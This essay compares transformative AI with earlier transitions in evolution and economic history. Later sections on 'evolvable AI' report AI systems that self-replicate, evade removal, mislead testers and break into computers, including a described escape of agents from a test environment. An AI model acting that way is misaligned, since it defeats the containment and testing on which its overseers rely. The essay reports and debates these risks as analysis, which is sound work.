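# Transformative AI and the earlier transitions in the history of optimisation: one more phase transition or an unprecedented break?

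## What it means to call a change a phase transition or a break

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did. People often describe the history of life and humanity as a series of long periods, each with its own settled pattern of change, separated by much shorter transitions: the first molecules that copied themselves, human culture, farming and industry. Transformative AI might be the next transition, or it might differ so much from all the earlier ones that they are a poor guide to it.

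Writers on the subject hold three positions. Some think AI is one more phase transition, a fairly quick change from one lasting regime to another, of a kind that has happened before. Others think it is a break, a change so unlike the earlier ones in some stated respect that knowing about them helps little. A third group thinks AI is an ordinary technology within the industrial era, more like electricity than farming.

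Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what a human mind can) will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how to read the history of technology, and only secondarily about the machines. That seems half right. Part of the dispute is over what words such as "phase" and "unprecedented" mean, and people can settle that part by defining their terms. The rest is about things people can look up or measure, such as how long a transition took and who did the work afterwards.

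The definition of transformative AI has the same problem. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed it in 2016, and gave as examples systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science and engineering. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) complains that nobody has made clear what it would take for such advances to cause change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Industrialisation altered economic growth, family size, work and politics, and AI could match it in one of these areas but fall short in the others.

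### Optimisation and its two levels

An optimisation process is anything that reliably finds rare, well-performing designs or outcomes in a large space of possibilities. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, explains the idea with a car whose owner wants to travel. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of the car's parts would roll, let alone carry the owner as well as the original does. Engineers find the rare arrangements that work by planning, while natural selection finds rare, well-performing designs without planning, because variants that copy themselves more efficiently leave more copies. Yudkowsky grants that neither people nor evolution have consistent goals, so describing them as optimisation processes is only an approximation.

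He then separates the process that does the optimising, which he calls the meta level, from the things it produces, the object level. Before humans existed, cats and butterflies belonged to the object level, while natural selection and sexual recombination (the mixing of genes from two parents) belonged to the meta level. The object level is far more complicated. A short list of rules can describe natural selection but not a cat. The object level also changes constantly, while the meta level hardly changes at all. A new adaptation makes further adaptations possible without changing how selection works, just as a new technology makes further technologies possible without changing the inventor's brain.

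On Yudkowsky's account, the rare changes that reach the meta level start new epochs. Sex did this for organisms, and science did it, more shallowly, for human thought. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that "the rules of change" altered. He expects a break because an AI able to redesign itself would leave no part of the optimiser fixed, though he admits that this is reasoning by analogy. Farming does not fit the scheme neatly, because it enormously changed how people lived, yet the first farmers had the same brains as the foragers before them. A list of transitions based on the meta level will therefore differ from one based on the economy.

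### From freezing water to history

A system is in equilibrium when it returns to the same state after small disturbances, so long as its basic constraints stay the same. Water in a glass at room temperature settles again after someone stirs it, and melts a splinter of ice that falls in. If the glass cools from 20 degrees Celsius to 1 degree, the water stays liquid. At zero, under ordinary pressure, liquid and ice are equally stable. Just below zero, ice is more stable, and the water freezes. A smooth change in temperature has abruptly turned a liquid that flows into a solid that holds its shape, which physicists call a phase transition.

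Some details of phase transitions matter for the comparison with history. Ice forms first at particular spots, called nucleation sites, and spreads outward, so ice and liquid coexist for a while. Water can also stay liquid below zero for some time, in a state that is only precariously stable. Some phase transitions involve no jump. For example, the magnetism of magnetised iron fades continuously to nothing as the iron warms towards a critical temperature. Physicists describe these changes using an order parameter, a quantity such as density or magnetisation that behaves differently on either side of the transition.

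The most useful idea to apply to history is the mismatch between cause and effect. An underlying condition, such as population density or the price of computing, can change gradually for a long time with little effect and then push a society into a different way of working. Nucleation also has a rough counterpart in history. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) uses it to argue that advanced AI will spread from many local beginnings, as ice does, rather than arrive as one overwhelmingly powerful machine.

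Much of the rest is metaphor. A physicist can predict the temperature at which water will freeze, repeat the experiment and melt the ice again. Nobody knows what corresponds to temperature in human history, the cases are few, and an industrial society does not turn back into a farming one when conditions change slightly. The great eras were also not equilibria in any plain sense, because population and output grew during them; at most, the rate or manner of growth held steady. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a stronger claim, that networks of interacting people follow the same statistical dynamics as matter. Its examples are viral controversies and the Arab Spring, in which very large numbers of people aligned as small magnets do. The claim is plausible for opinion, which can shift in days, but these examples are weak evidence about changes that took centuries or millennia.

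The word "phase" can mislead. The forecaster Ege Erdil describes foraging, farming and industry as phases of the world economy in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, called the word a "sleight of hand" because it suggests a common law behind what may be a few barely related events. A neutral word such as "epoch" would suggest this less. Erdil replied that his essay did not contain enough evidence to justify the term, though he thought more detailed history did. In a separate exchange about British growth figures, he conceded that the picture was less clear than he had believed.

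### The argument in four steps

The argument for treating transformative AI as another phase transition is that history has repeatedly settled into stable regimes, each of which ended when something lifted a constraint on it. Transformative AI would lift another such constraint, so on this argument the earlier transitions are a guide to what AI will do.

The argument's first premise is that the past is a series of abrupt transitions between steadier economic eras, as the economist Robin Hanson claims in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article in IEEE Spectrum. Erdil builds on the same estimates of world output that Hanson uses. Others read those estimates as a single accelerating curve with no separate phases, and if they are right, that premise is false.

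The claim about constraints has less support. In *Uncharted Waters*, a commentary on Hanson, Peter Saint-Andre says outright that every such shift needs new modes of production and organisation that overcome the limits of the previous phase. Hanson is more guarded, and says economists do not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the guests warns against explaining that revolution by extra horsepower alone, and expects very capable AI to be likewise one factor among many. With hindsight, one can always name a limit that an era had and its successor lacked, so the claim needs evidence from each transition that the limit actually held the old regime in place.

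Hanson gives a more detailed argument for the step about AI. Improving one small part of a large system yields diminishing returns, so a great acceleration has to come from something that affects nearly everything. Radical advances in manufacturing would not be enough, since in his figures the capital costs they would cut made up less than a tenth of American output. He calls human time and attention the "one permanent shortage" in the economy, and easing it would have a broad enough effect because about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages.

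Hanson also answers the objection that machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without any such explosion. He argues that, until now, machines that took over some tasks mostly raised the value of the tasks left to people. He pictures machine ability as a rising sea and human tasks as land. If the land includes a wide plateau of jobs that need about the same level of ability, a small further rise floods all of it at once. The physics comparison is useful here because a smooth change in one quantity produces an abrupt change in another, and Hanson explains why. He had in mind computer copies of scanned human brains, not today's AI systems, but the argument needs only that machines do most mental tasks about as well as people and are cheap to copy. Those who regard AI as an ordinary technology reject this step, or at least doubt that AI will reach that level soon.

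Hanson and Erdil draw modest conclusions from past transitions. Hanson calls them some of the "few concrete guides" available, but adds that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue. Erdil treats them as the only reference class, meaning the only set of past events from which to predict this one, and says two cases are the bare minimum for judging how much outcomes vary. He infers that such transitions can happen, that they are quick by the standards of the people living through them, and that signs of them appear less than half an economic doubling time ahead, which is under a decade for a world economy that doubles about every 20 years. He does not infer what the next era will look like, because someone in the year 1400 would have had little reason to single out industry.

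The four steps are not a proof. They fail if a shortage of minds differs from earlier shortages in a way that matters, and those who expect a break argue that it does. Definitions can hide this problem. Erdil defines transformative AI as AI that triggers a phase transition, which makes it true by definition that transformative AI would bring one. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses "phase transition" for shifts that are rapid "but still governable". In physics, a phase transition need not be governable, and whether societies could govern this one is part of the disagreement.

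### How the idea reached AI

The comparison is older than the current technology. In *John von Neumann*, his obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to them to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the usual way. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, not a quotation from von Neumann.

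Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, returned to that sentence in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann meant normal progress, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. His best analogy was the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials faster still would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from lower animals. The analogy supports both the phase-transition view and the break view, because it gives AI a precedent, but one so large that little in recorded history resembles it.

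In *Phase transitions and Singularities* (2001), a post to a mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney compared the change to boiling. He imagined it starting with a small group and growing, like bubbles of steam at the bottom of a pan. He also noted that a liquid can become a gas without boiling if it goes around the critical point, the temperature and pressure beyond which the two are no longer distinct. People might pass into a new era in the same way and notice only afterwards. Finney called the analogy "somewhat ill-fitting", but it illustrates a useful distinction between how different a new state is and how suddenly it arrives. In a reply the next day, Sandberg (2001) began to look for something to measure, starting with the differing abilities of intelligent beings to change the world.

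Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, quotes two heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, saying that the singularity has begun. It also reports that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. People still chose the research goals and checked the results.

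### Four senses of "unprecedented"

When someone calls AI unprecedented, the claim may be about its speed, its mechanism, the position in which it leaves humans, or its finality.

How fast a transition is depends on whether it is measured in calendar years or against the doubling time of the economy before it. A ten-year transition would take far fewer years than the transitions to farming or industry did. Relative to the preceding era, it might be ordinary, because on Hanson's figures both earlier transitions took much less time than the old economy needed to double, and the present economy doubles in about 15 years.

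The mechanism is whatever drives the change. Natural selection and human brains drove the earlier transitions, and AI that improves AI would be a new kind of driver. Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling continuity from rupture. One, on mechanism, is whether systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Another, on speed, is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

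Displacement alone would be nothing new. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that past transitions regularly displaced earlier ways of organising society, as farming displaced foraging. But humans ran the farms and factories that came next, whereas Vinge thought a superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Hanson expected something milder, in which human labour no longer earns most income while owners of land and businesses grow very rich. Whether a change counts as a break also depends heavily on whose point of view is taken. Makrehchi lists the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, among the shocks that existing states and markets absorbed, but that description does not fit the experience of the peoples of the Americas, whose numbers collapsed.

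A transition is final if no comparable transition follows it, or none that humans bring about. Vinge quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's claim is about human inventors and doesn't rule out machines starting further transitions. When asked what would follow an AI-driven phase, Erdil guessed that another shift would come within a few decades at most.

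A change can be normal in one of these senses and a break in another. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, places AI third in a series of transformations in how complex information spreads, after life and language, but still calls it unprecedented because the most complex processing of information is no longer confined to human brains. Hanson's article shows how easily a writer can move from one claim to the other. In the printed version, he predicts a discontinuity "more dramatic" than those of farming and industry, but on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called this too bold and said that his last draft had predicted only an equally dramatic one.

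Erdil gives the example of aluminium gas cooled from 3,000 kelvin almost to absolute zero. The gas condenses into a liquid, then freezes, and finally becomes a superconductor, which carries electric current without resistance. All three changes are phase transitions. Density is a natural quantity to track through the first two, but the third shows up in how the metal conducts, so someone who recorded only density could have missed it.

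## The major transitions in evolution, and whether AI would be the next

The oldest transitions in the series are biological. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a theory of these transitions to explain why some lineages had become so much more complex, when natural selection does not require it and bacteria have done very well by staying simple. Szathmáry now applies the theory to AI and fears that AI will replace or dominate people. Other biologists start from the same theory but expect AI and people to merge.

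The whole theory presupposes something that copies itself, but nobody knows what the first replicator was. Many biologists favour RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, because an RNA molecule can carry a sequence and can also speed up reactions, perhaps including those that copy sequences. Once copying began, with occasional errors, the sequences that copied themselves faster or lasted longer became more common. This is natural selection, so the first replicator started the first optimisation process. Earlier chemistry had produced good designs only by luck, so there was no previous optimisation process to displace. Nobody knows how long this took. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) notes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that no examples of the earliest stages survive to study.

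### The list and its two marks

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a major transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) quotes another feature of these transitions from their work: things that could reproduce independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger unit after it. For example, a gene on a chromosome normally passes to the next generation only with the rest of the chromosome.

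Their list has eight entries. The dates below are rough modern estimates, and the evidence for the first three is very thin. The last two columns are simplified, but they show how well each entry fits the definition.

| Transition | Rough date | New way of handling information | What stopped reproducing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying molecules gather in compartments | About 4 billion years ago | None clear | The molecules |
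| Separate genes join into chromosomes | About 4 billion years ago | Linked genes pass on together | Genes |
| DNA and proteins take over work that RNA had done | Before 3.5 billion years ago | The genetic code | Nothing |
| Two microbes form the complex cell | About 2 billion years ago | One cell inherits genes from two lineages | Both microbes |
| Sex | Over 1 billion years ago | Offspring combine the genes of two parents | Organisms that had needed no partner |
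| Animals, plants and fungi with specialised cells | From about 1 billion years ago | Cells pass on which genes are active | Cells |
| Colonies with sterile workers | From about 150 million years ago | None clear | The workers |
| Human societies with language | Probably the last few hundred thousand years | Language | Nothing |

The major transitions are a small and mixed set of cases. The biologist Rob Brooks, in a column that also appears as QOSHE's *Evolvable AI*, counts eight, or perhaps only seven, in nearly 4 billion years. The genetic code changed how cells store information without creating a larger unit, while ant colonies are larger units that inherit information much as solitary insects do. Language let people pass on knowledge in a new way without anyone losing the ability to reproduce. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) therefore describes the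 broad theory as rather heterogeneous.

Many biologists responded by narrowing the concept of a major transition. They now study evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which separate units become parts of a new evolutionary individual. An evolutionary individual belongs to a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, so that natural selection acts on each member as a whole. The standard cases are chromosomes, the complex cell, many-celled organisms and insect colonies. They nest like Russian dolls, as Rainey puts it. A bee colony reproduces as a whole and consists of bees, which are made of cells, which contain chromosomes made of genes.

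The narrower theory has one clear subject, but it excludes the genetic code and probably language. Other work takes a broader view. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) includes nervous systems and cumulative human culture among the major transitions. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that a transition should change what can evolve afterwards, and by that standard they find five in the history of animal nervous systems alone.

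Whether AI would be "the next major transition" depends heavily on which version of the theory one uses. If a new way of storing and passing on information is enough, AI has a good claim, but so do writing and printing, and major transitions are no longer limited to a handful of events in the history of life. If a transition requires a new evolutionary individual, today's AI does not qualify, and the question becomes what would have to change for it to qualify.

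### What the absorbed microbe lost and gained

Among the major transitions, biologists most often compare AI with the origin of the complex cell. About 2 billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. This merger produced the complex cells that make up all animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell that supply most of its usable energy. In another article, Rainey (2023) calls the merger an "indisputable fact", because the nucleus shares genes with living archaea and the mitochondria share genes with living bacteria.

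The relationship was probably loose at first and may have been hostile. Once the partners reproduced together, natural selection acted on the pair, and pairs that worked well left more descendants. The bacterium lost most of its genes. A free-living bacterium usually has thousands, whereas human mitochondria have 37. Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus and others disappeared, so a mitochondrion now depends on proteins that the rest of the cell makes and cannot live outside it.

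The bacterium that became the mitochondrion got shelter, a steady supply of food and a huge number of descendants, which are now in nearly every cell of every animal, plant and fungus. The host got a large source of energy, though biologists dispute how much of its later complexity this explains. The bacterium did extremely well by the usual evolutionary measure, the number of copies. A person in the same position might well judge success differently, which matters when biologists describe a merger with AI as a success.

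The bacteria and archaea that stayed outside the merger still vastly outnumber complex cells. Going from the first partnership to a cell with all the modern parts may have taken hundreds of millions of years.

It is also puzzling how any such group starts to reproduce as a group. Natural selection among groups can refine group reproduction, but it cannot begin until groups already reproduce in some fashion. Rainey proposes that the environment can make groups reproduce before they evolve the ability to do so themselves, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can only stay there by forming mats around reeds. The reeds keep the mats separate. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells drift over from another mat and start a new one, which resembles the mat they came from. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although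 the bacteria have evolved no special ability to form a group.

His colleagues tried something similar in the laboratory. They put equal mixtures of two strains of bacteria, which differed only in whether they glowed red or green, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they instead kept the communities closest to yellow, an even mix of red and green, mixed communities persisted. A rule imposed from outside had made selection among groups outweigh selection among cells. Rainey predicts that, with more time, such communities would evolve interactions that kept the mixture stable without the rule. The experiment was too short to establish this, and his argument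 about AI depends on something like it being true.

### Long periods, but not quiet ones

The picture of history as stable periods separated by short transitions only partly fits this record. Geologists do call the period from about 1.8 billion to 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion". But the periods between the listed events also include the build-up of oxygen in the air from about 2.4 billion years ago, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago and several mass extinctions. These were large changes at what Yudkowsky calls the object level. The meta level, meaning which units reproduced and how they passed on information, stayed nearly the same.

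The comparison with freezing water has another weakness. Ice replaces the water it forms from, whereas the major transitions mostly added new kinds of organism and left the old ones in place. Several also happened more than once. Many separate lineages evolved multicellular bodies, and ants, termites and bees evolved sterile workers independently. "Transition" therefore sometimes means a type of change that different lineages went through at different times, rather than a single change that moved the whole world into a new phase.

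Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's framework is explicitly not a list of what human intelligence required, though people sometimes read it that way and add AI as the next step. This reading confuses it with a theory the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, that intelligent life depends on a few hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Humans appeared rather late in the period during which the Earth can support complex life, as one would expect if they needed several such steps. Some of the major transitions may be candidates for hard steps, but the 2024 reassessment of Carter's model says that using them as a ready-made list is a category error.

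The reassessment also describes an alternative with no hard steps. On this account, which is still a proposal, the important innovations came without extraordinary luck once the Earth's surface had become suitable for them, for instance once there was enough oxygen. If that is right, the biological record looks a little more like freezing water after all, because slow environmental changes determined when new forms of life could appear. Either way, the record doesn't show when the next transition will come, and neither theory implies that cells and humans were stages on the way to AI.

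### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry returned to the theory in April 2026 in a Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) paper with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper is about what they call evolvable AI, which the abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, describes as AI whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest that evolvable AI could change both the units of evolution and the material evolution works on, and they call the result a possible "Life 2.0".

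Evolution in Darwin's sense needs individuals that vary, offspring that inherit the differences, and some effect of those differences on how many offspring there are. None of this has to involve DNA. A copy of an AI system could inherit its prompts, memories, code or learned settings, and a model could produce variants by rewriting them. In a letter responding to the paper, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check any deployment for five properties:

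- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- Something modifies them, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-rewriting.
- Rewards, benchmarks, market success or the ability to evade removal affect which versions survive.
- The system can act on the world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like.

A fairly weak model could have all of these while a very capable one lacks most of them, so Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence.

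They distinguish two settings. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody does, and systems spread according to how effectively they copy themselves. The philosopher Maarten Boudry retells their examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Genetic algorithms, which programmers have used since the 1960s, belong to the breeder scenario. The programmer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps those that score best, varies them and repeats the process.

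Tierra, a simulation confined to a sealed computer, is an example of the ecosystem scenario. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no assigned goal. Parasites evolved that lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. This is decent evidence that cheating does not require intelligence, but weaker evidence about commercial AI, because Tierra's programs had nothing to do except reproduce.

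Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving coding agents (programs that use a language model to write and run code). It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that do well can become parents. Since the agents also write the modifications, better coders may produce better offspring.

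Their case for danger goes beyond this one system. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the main arguments. Breeders of plants and animals selected for traits such as yield, which did not affect their ability to control the organism, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing would also favour the systems best at getting round it, just as antibiotics have favoured resistant bacteria. Harm does not require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates the behaviour of mammals. AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because copies can inherit what earlier versions learned and changes need not be random.

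The argument about antibiotics is the strongest of these because it follows from how selection works and needs no assumption about what AI systems want. But it applies only once there is a reproducing population to contain. The argument about intelligence also applies to breeding, so it matters more for AI as it exists today. Boudry disputes this argument the most.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already conceded in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger societies if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision. But he denies that this is close. Companies, customers and regulators currently favour helpful, obedient AI, so selection works against selfishness. In his view, the Darwin Gödel Machine is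 still a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

The PNAS paper partly anticipated this. Anyone can copy and alter models whose developers have published the weights, and many different users then decide which versions spread. The paper describes this as more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that it resembles the ordinary history of farming, in which thousands of people bred dogs and crops for their own purposes with no central plan. A criminal who selects a model for its skill at fraud is still a breeder, and the harm still comes from what the criminal wants.

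This seems right while people do the selecting, but the boundary is less sharp than Boudry's terms suggest. If a company keeps whichever version of a product holds users' attention longest, people have chosen the target but not the particular behaviours that achieve it. This selection could produce manipulative systems even if nobody wanted them. Boudry would call that a familiar problem of bad incentives, like addictive cigarettes. That may be so, but the process can be unsafe even if it counts as domestication.

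Boudry also argues that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. After decades of improvement, chess programs play far better than any human and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas coding agents can run commands, find passwords and start new processes on other machines. The chess example shows that skill alone is harmless, but it provides little evidence about skill combined with this kind of access.

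Boudry then sent a shorter version of his argument to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that when experts disagree about whether a technology could bring down human society, regulators should act on the worst outcome that expert opinion allows. They add that breeding can also go wrong, because as systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. On how near the danger is, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which systems broke into computers and installed copies there. They say evolution did not produce these abilities, but they argue that the abilities make a move into the ecosystem scenario possible.

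Boudry replied in a further essay, *What Does AI Want?* He points out that breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour, and for thousands of years knew nothing about genes. He objects to the precautionary principle because refusing a technology also does harm, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. Deception helps an animal leave more offspring, but whether a chatbot's false statement succeeds has no comparable consequence for the chatbot.

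That last point is more useful as a remark about the word "deception" than as reassurance. An AI system that misleads its testers, for whatever reason, can do damage, as Boudry partly admits, and testers who judge it by its behaviour will keep the wrong version. The reply about dogs is similarly incomplete, since no dog could have recognised that a breeder was testing it.

One reader answered Boudry with the case of OpenAI agents that escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident casts doubt on the assumption of total domestication. Evolution would require generations of altered copies, some of which do better than others, whereas these agents only escaped and spread over a few days. But the incident suggests that containment, one of the barriers between breeding and ecology, can fail before any evolution has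 taken place.

The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry even thinks that some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and would then be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting the feral kind, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he gives an exception, which is that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI is different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the defenders can keep up with feral AI, which the biology of parasites does not settle.

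### A new individual made of people and machines

In the PNAS paper on evolvable AI, the new evolutionary unit is the AI itself. In the same journal in September 2025, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg had suggested that the unit could be people and AI together. Their article opens by imagining an AI system, spread through a society's institutions, that advises people and learns from them but does not need to reproduce. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints this opening. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) says that people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. The signs it lists are that AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, that people train AI which then shapes their behaviour, and that people increasingly rely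 on AI for memory and decisions.

These signs show dependence, which is not enough for a major transition, since people also depend on cities and the electricity grid. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out three further conditions. Combinations of human and AI would have to differ from one another, they would have to reproduce as combinations, with offspring that resembled their parents, and the inherited differences would have to affect how many descendants each combination left. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" when one of the parts originated inside the lineage, as AI did among humans. The complex cell, by contrast, joined two lineages that had long been separate.

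Rainey considers three ways in which this might happen. AI might persist as a kind of infrastructure that developers keep retraining, which he thinks roughly describes today's large language models. It could then affect which people have children, but the human–AI combination would not itself reproduce, so he places this case largely outside full individuality. This qualification is significant because he and Hochberg had described just such a system the year before. They had argued only that it could become part of a new individual, and the later paper shows how much it would still lack.

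Alternatively, AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form lasting partnerships with people. This scenario starts much like evolvable AI, and Rainey expects conflicts of interest that the partners would need some way to police. Finally, children might inherit AI from their parents. In the 2023 paper, he imagined a society that gives every child an AI device containing algorithms from the parents' devices and requires everyone to carry one. Like the reeds in the pond, the law would make separate things reproduce together until they could no longer function separately. Rainey regards such inheritance as the clearest candidate for a transition.

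His 2023 paper called some such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could set up the rule quickly, but the evolution it is supposed to bring about would be slow, because it depends on people having children. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and ten is not many for natural selection. If AI transforms the world within decades, it will do so long before a new biological individual has evolved in this way.

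Companies could provide a faster version. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were all stored in an AI system that someone could copy, a copy could start a similar firm elsewhere and recruit new staff. Such firms would have offspring, and competition would favour those whose copies did well. Rainey expects they would keep the people who complied with the system's decisions. This example needs the fewest strange assumptions of any he gives, but it makes the human part replaceable, since staff could join and leave without having inherited anything.

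Nejad Kourki reports four objections by the biologist Daniel McShea to calling human societies evolutionary individuals. People belong to many overlapping groups, while each cell belongs to one body. Societies mostly persist or grow instead of reproducing. People can usually change roles, but a muscle cell stays a muscle cell. Finally, when a new individual evolves, its parts tend to become simpler, and McShea finds little evidence of this in humans. Nejad Kourki thinks the lack of reproduction is the decisive problem. It counts equally against today's combinations of people and AI. A driver who cannot find the way without a phone has lost a skill, but the driver's children can still learn to read a map, whereas a mitochondrion cannot regain the genes it has lost.

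Even a successful transition may not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. For a person and an AI to form one thinker, Shi would want to see them jointly maintain and revise memories of events, use them in many kinds of task and keep them answerable to the person's goals. Shi classes integration this strong as "not established", whereas AI that only helps people find and organise information is common.

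### What membership of the class would mean for people

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes the most hopeful view of AI as a major transition. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life has become more complex largely through symbiosis, in which separate organisms join into wholes, and that AI continues the process. Part of his evidence is an experiment he and colleagues ran on short, random computer programs. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. After millions of these interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared and spread, although nobody had written them or rewarded copying.

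The experiment makes it more plausible that replicators can arise from very simple beginnings, but it gives much less support to the idea that humans and AI are natural partners. Biologists use "symbiosis" for many kinds of close association, including some in which one side does badly. In this broad sense, people have lived in symbiosis with wheat, horses and steam engines. If AI only continues this old pattern, it would not be a major transition in the narrow sense, and we could not tell from the pattern which partner would benefit.

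Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of the great transitions took autonomy from the parts and still led to more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey's 2026 paper draws a warning from the same history. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's power. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that began the arrangement, so people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they invented AI. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the related worry that selection on human-AI pairs could follow pressures that people find increasingly hard to understand in terms of their own values.

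These two readings are compatible, because Hochberg describes the new whole, which may be complex and stable, while Rainey asks what happens to one of its parts. A biologist can therefore hold that AI would be a normal event in the history of life and a disaster for humanity. Szathmáry's position is harsher, because evolvable AI that lived off the same resources as people would not need to keep them as a part of anything.

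Which precautions would work depends on which unit evolves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry would ban self-replicating agents but otherwise trusts breeders to keep selecting for docility. Such a ban would not prevent everything Rainey describes in his own papers, where a human–AI individual could also arise through rules on what children inherit or through the way firms copy their routines, without any AI system escaping.

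## Human brains and cumulative culture

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list ends with human societies and language. This is the closest precedent for AI because it is the clearest case of one optimisation process producing another that worked much faster and then overtook it. Natural selection made human brains. People now redesign crops, landscapes and machines far faster than natural selection works, using brains much like those of people who lived 100,000 years ago. Many who expect AI to be a break argue from this case, putting people in the place of natural selection and AI in the place of people.

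To compare the speeds, suppose carriers of a mutation leave 3 per cent more offspring than average in a population of 100,000. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the standard formulas. A mutation with advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, here 6 per cent. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size, or roughly 770 generations here. At 25 years a generation, that is about 19,000 years. A complex design takes much longer, because some of its parts are useful only once others have become common. Ten such mutations spreading one after another would take about 190,000 years, even if each appeared as soon as it was needed.

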